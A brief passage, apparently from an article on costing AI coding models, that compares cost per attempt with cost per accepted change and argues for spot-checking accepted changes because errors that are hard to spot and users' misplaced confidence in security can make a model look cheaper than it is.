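Opus costs 40 times as much per attempt but about 40% less per accepted change. But developers sometimes accept work that is wrong, so a model whose mistakes are hard to spot will look cheaper than it is. Eisele cites an earlier study in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code overall but were more confident that it was secure. A team that measures cost per accepted change should therefore also review a random sample of those changes.
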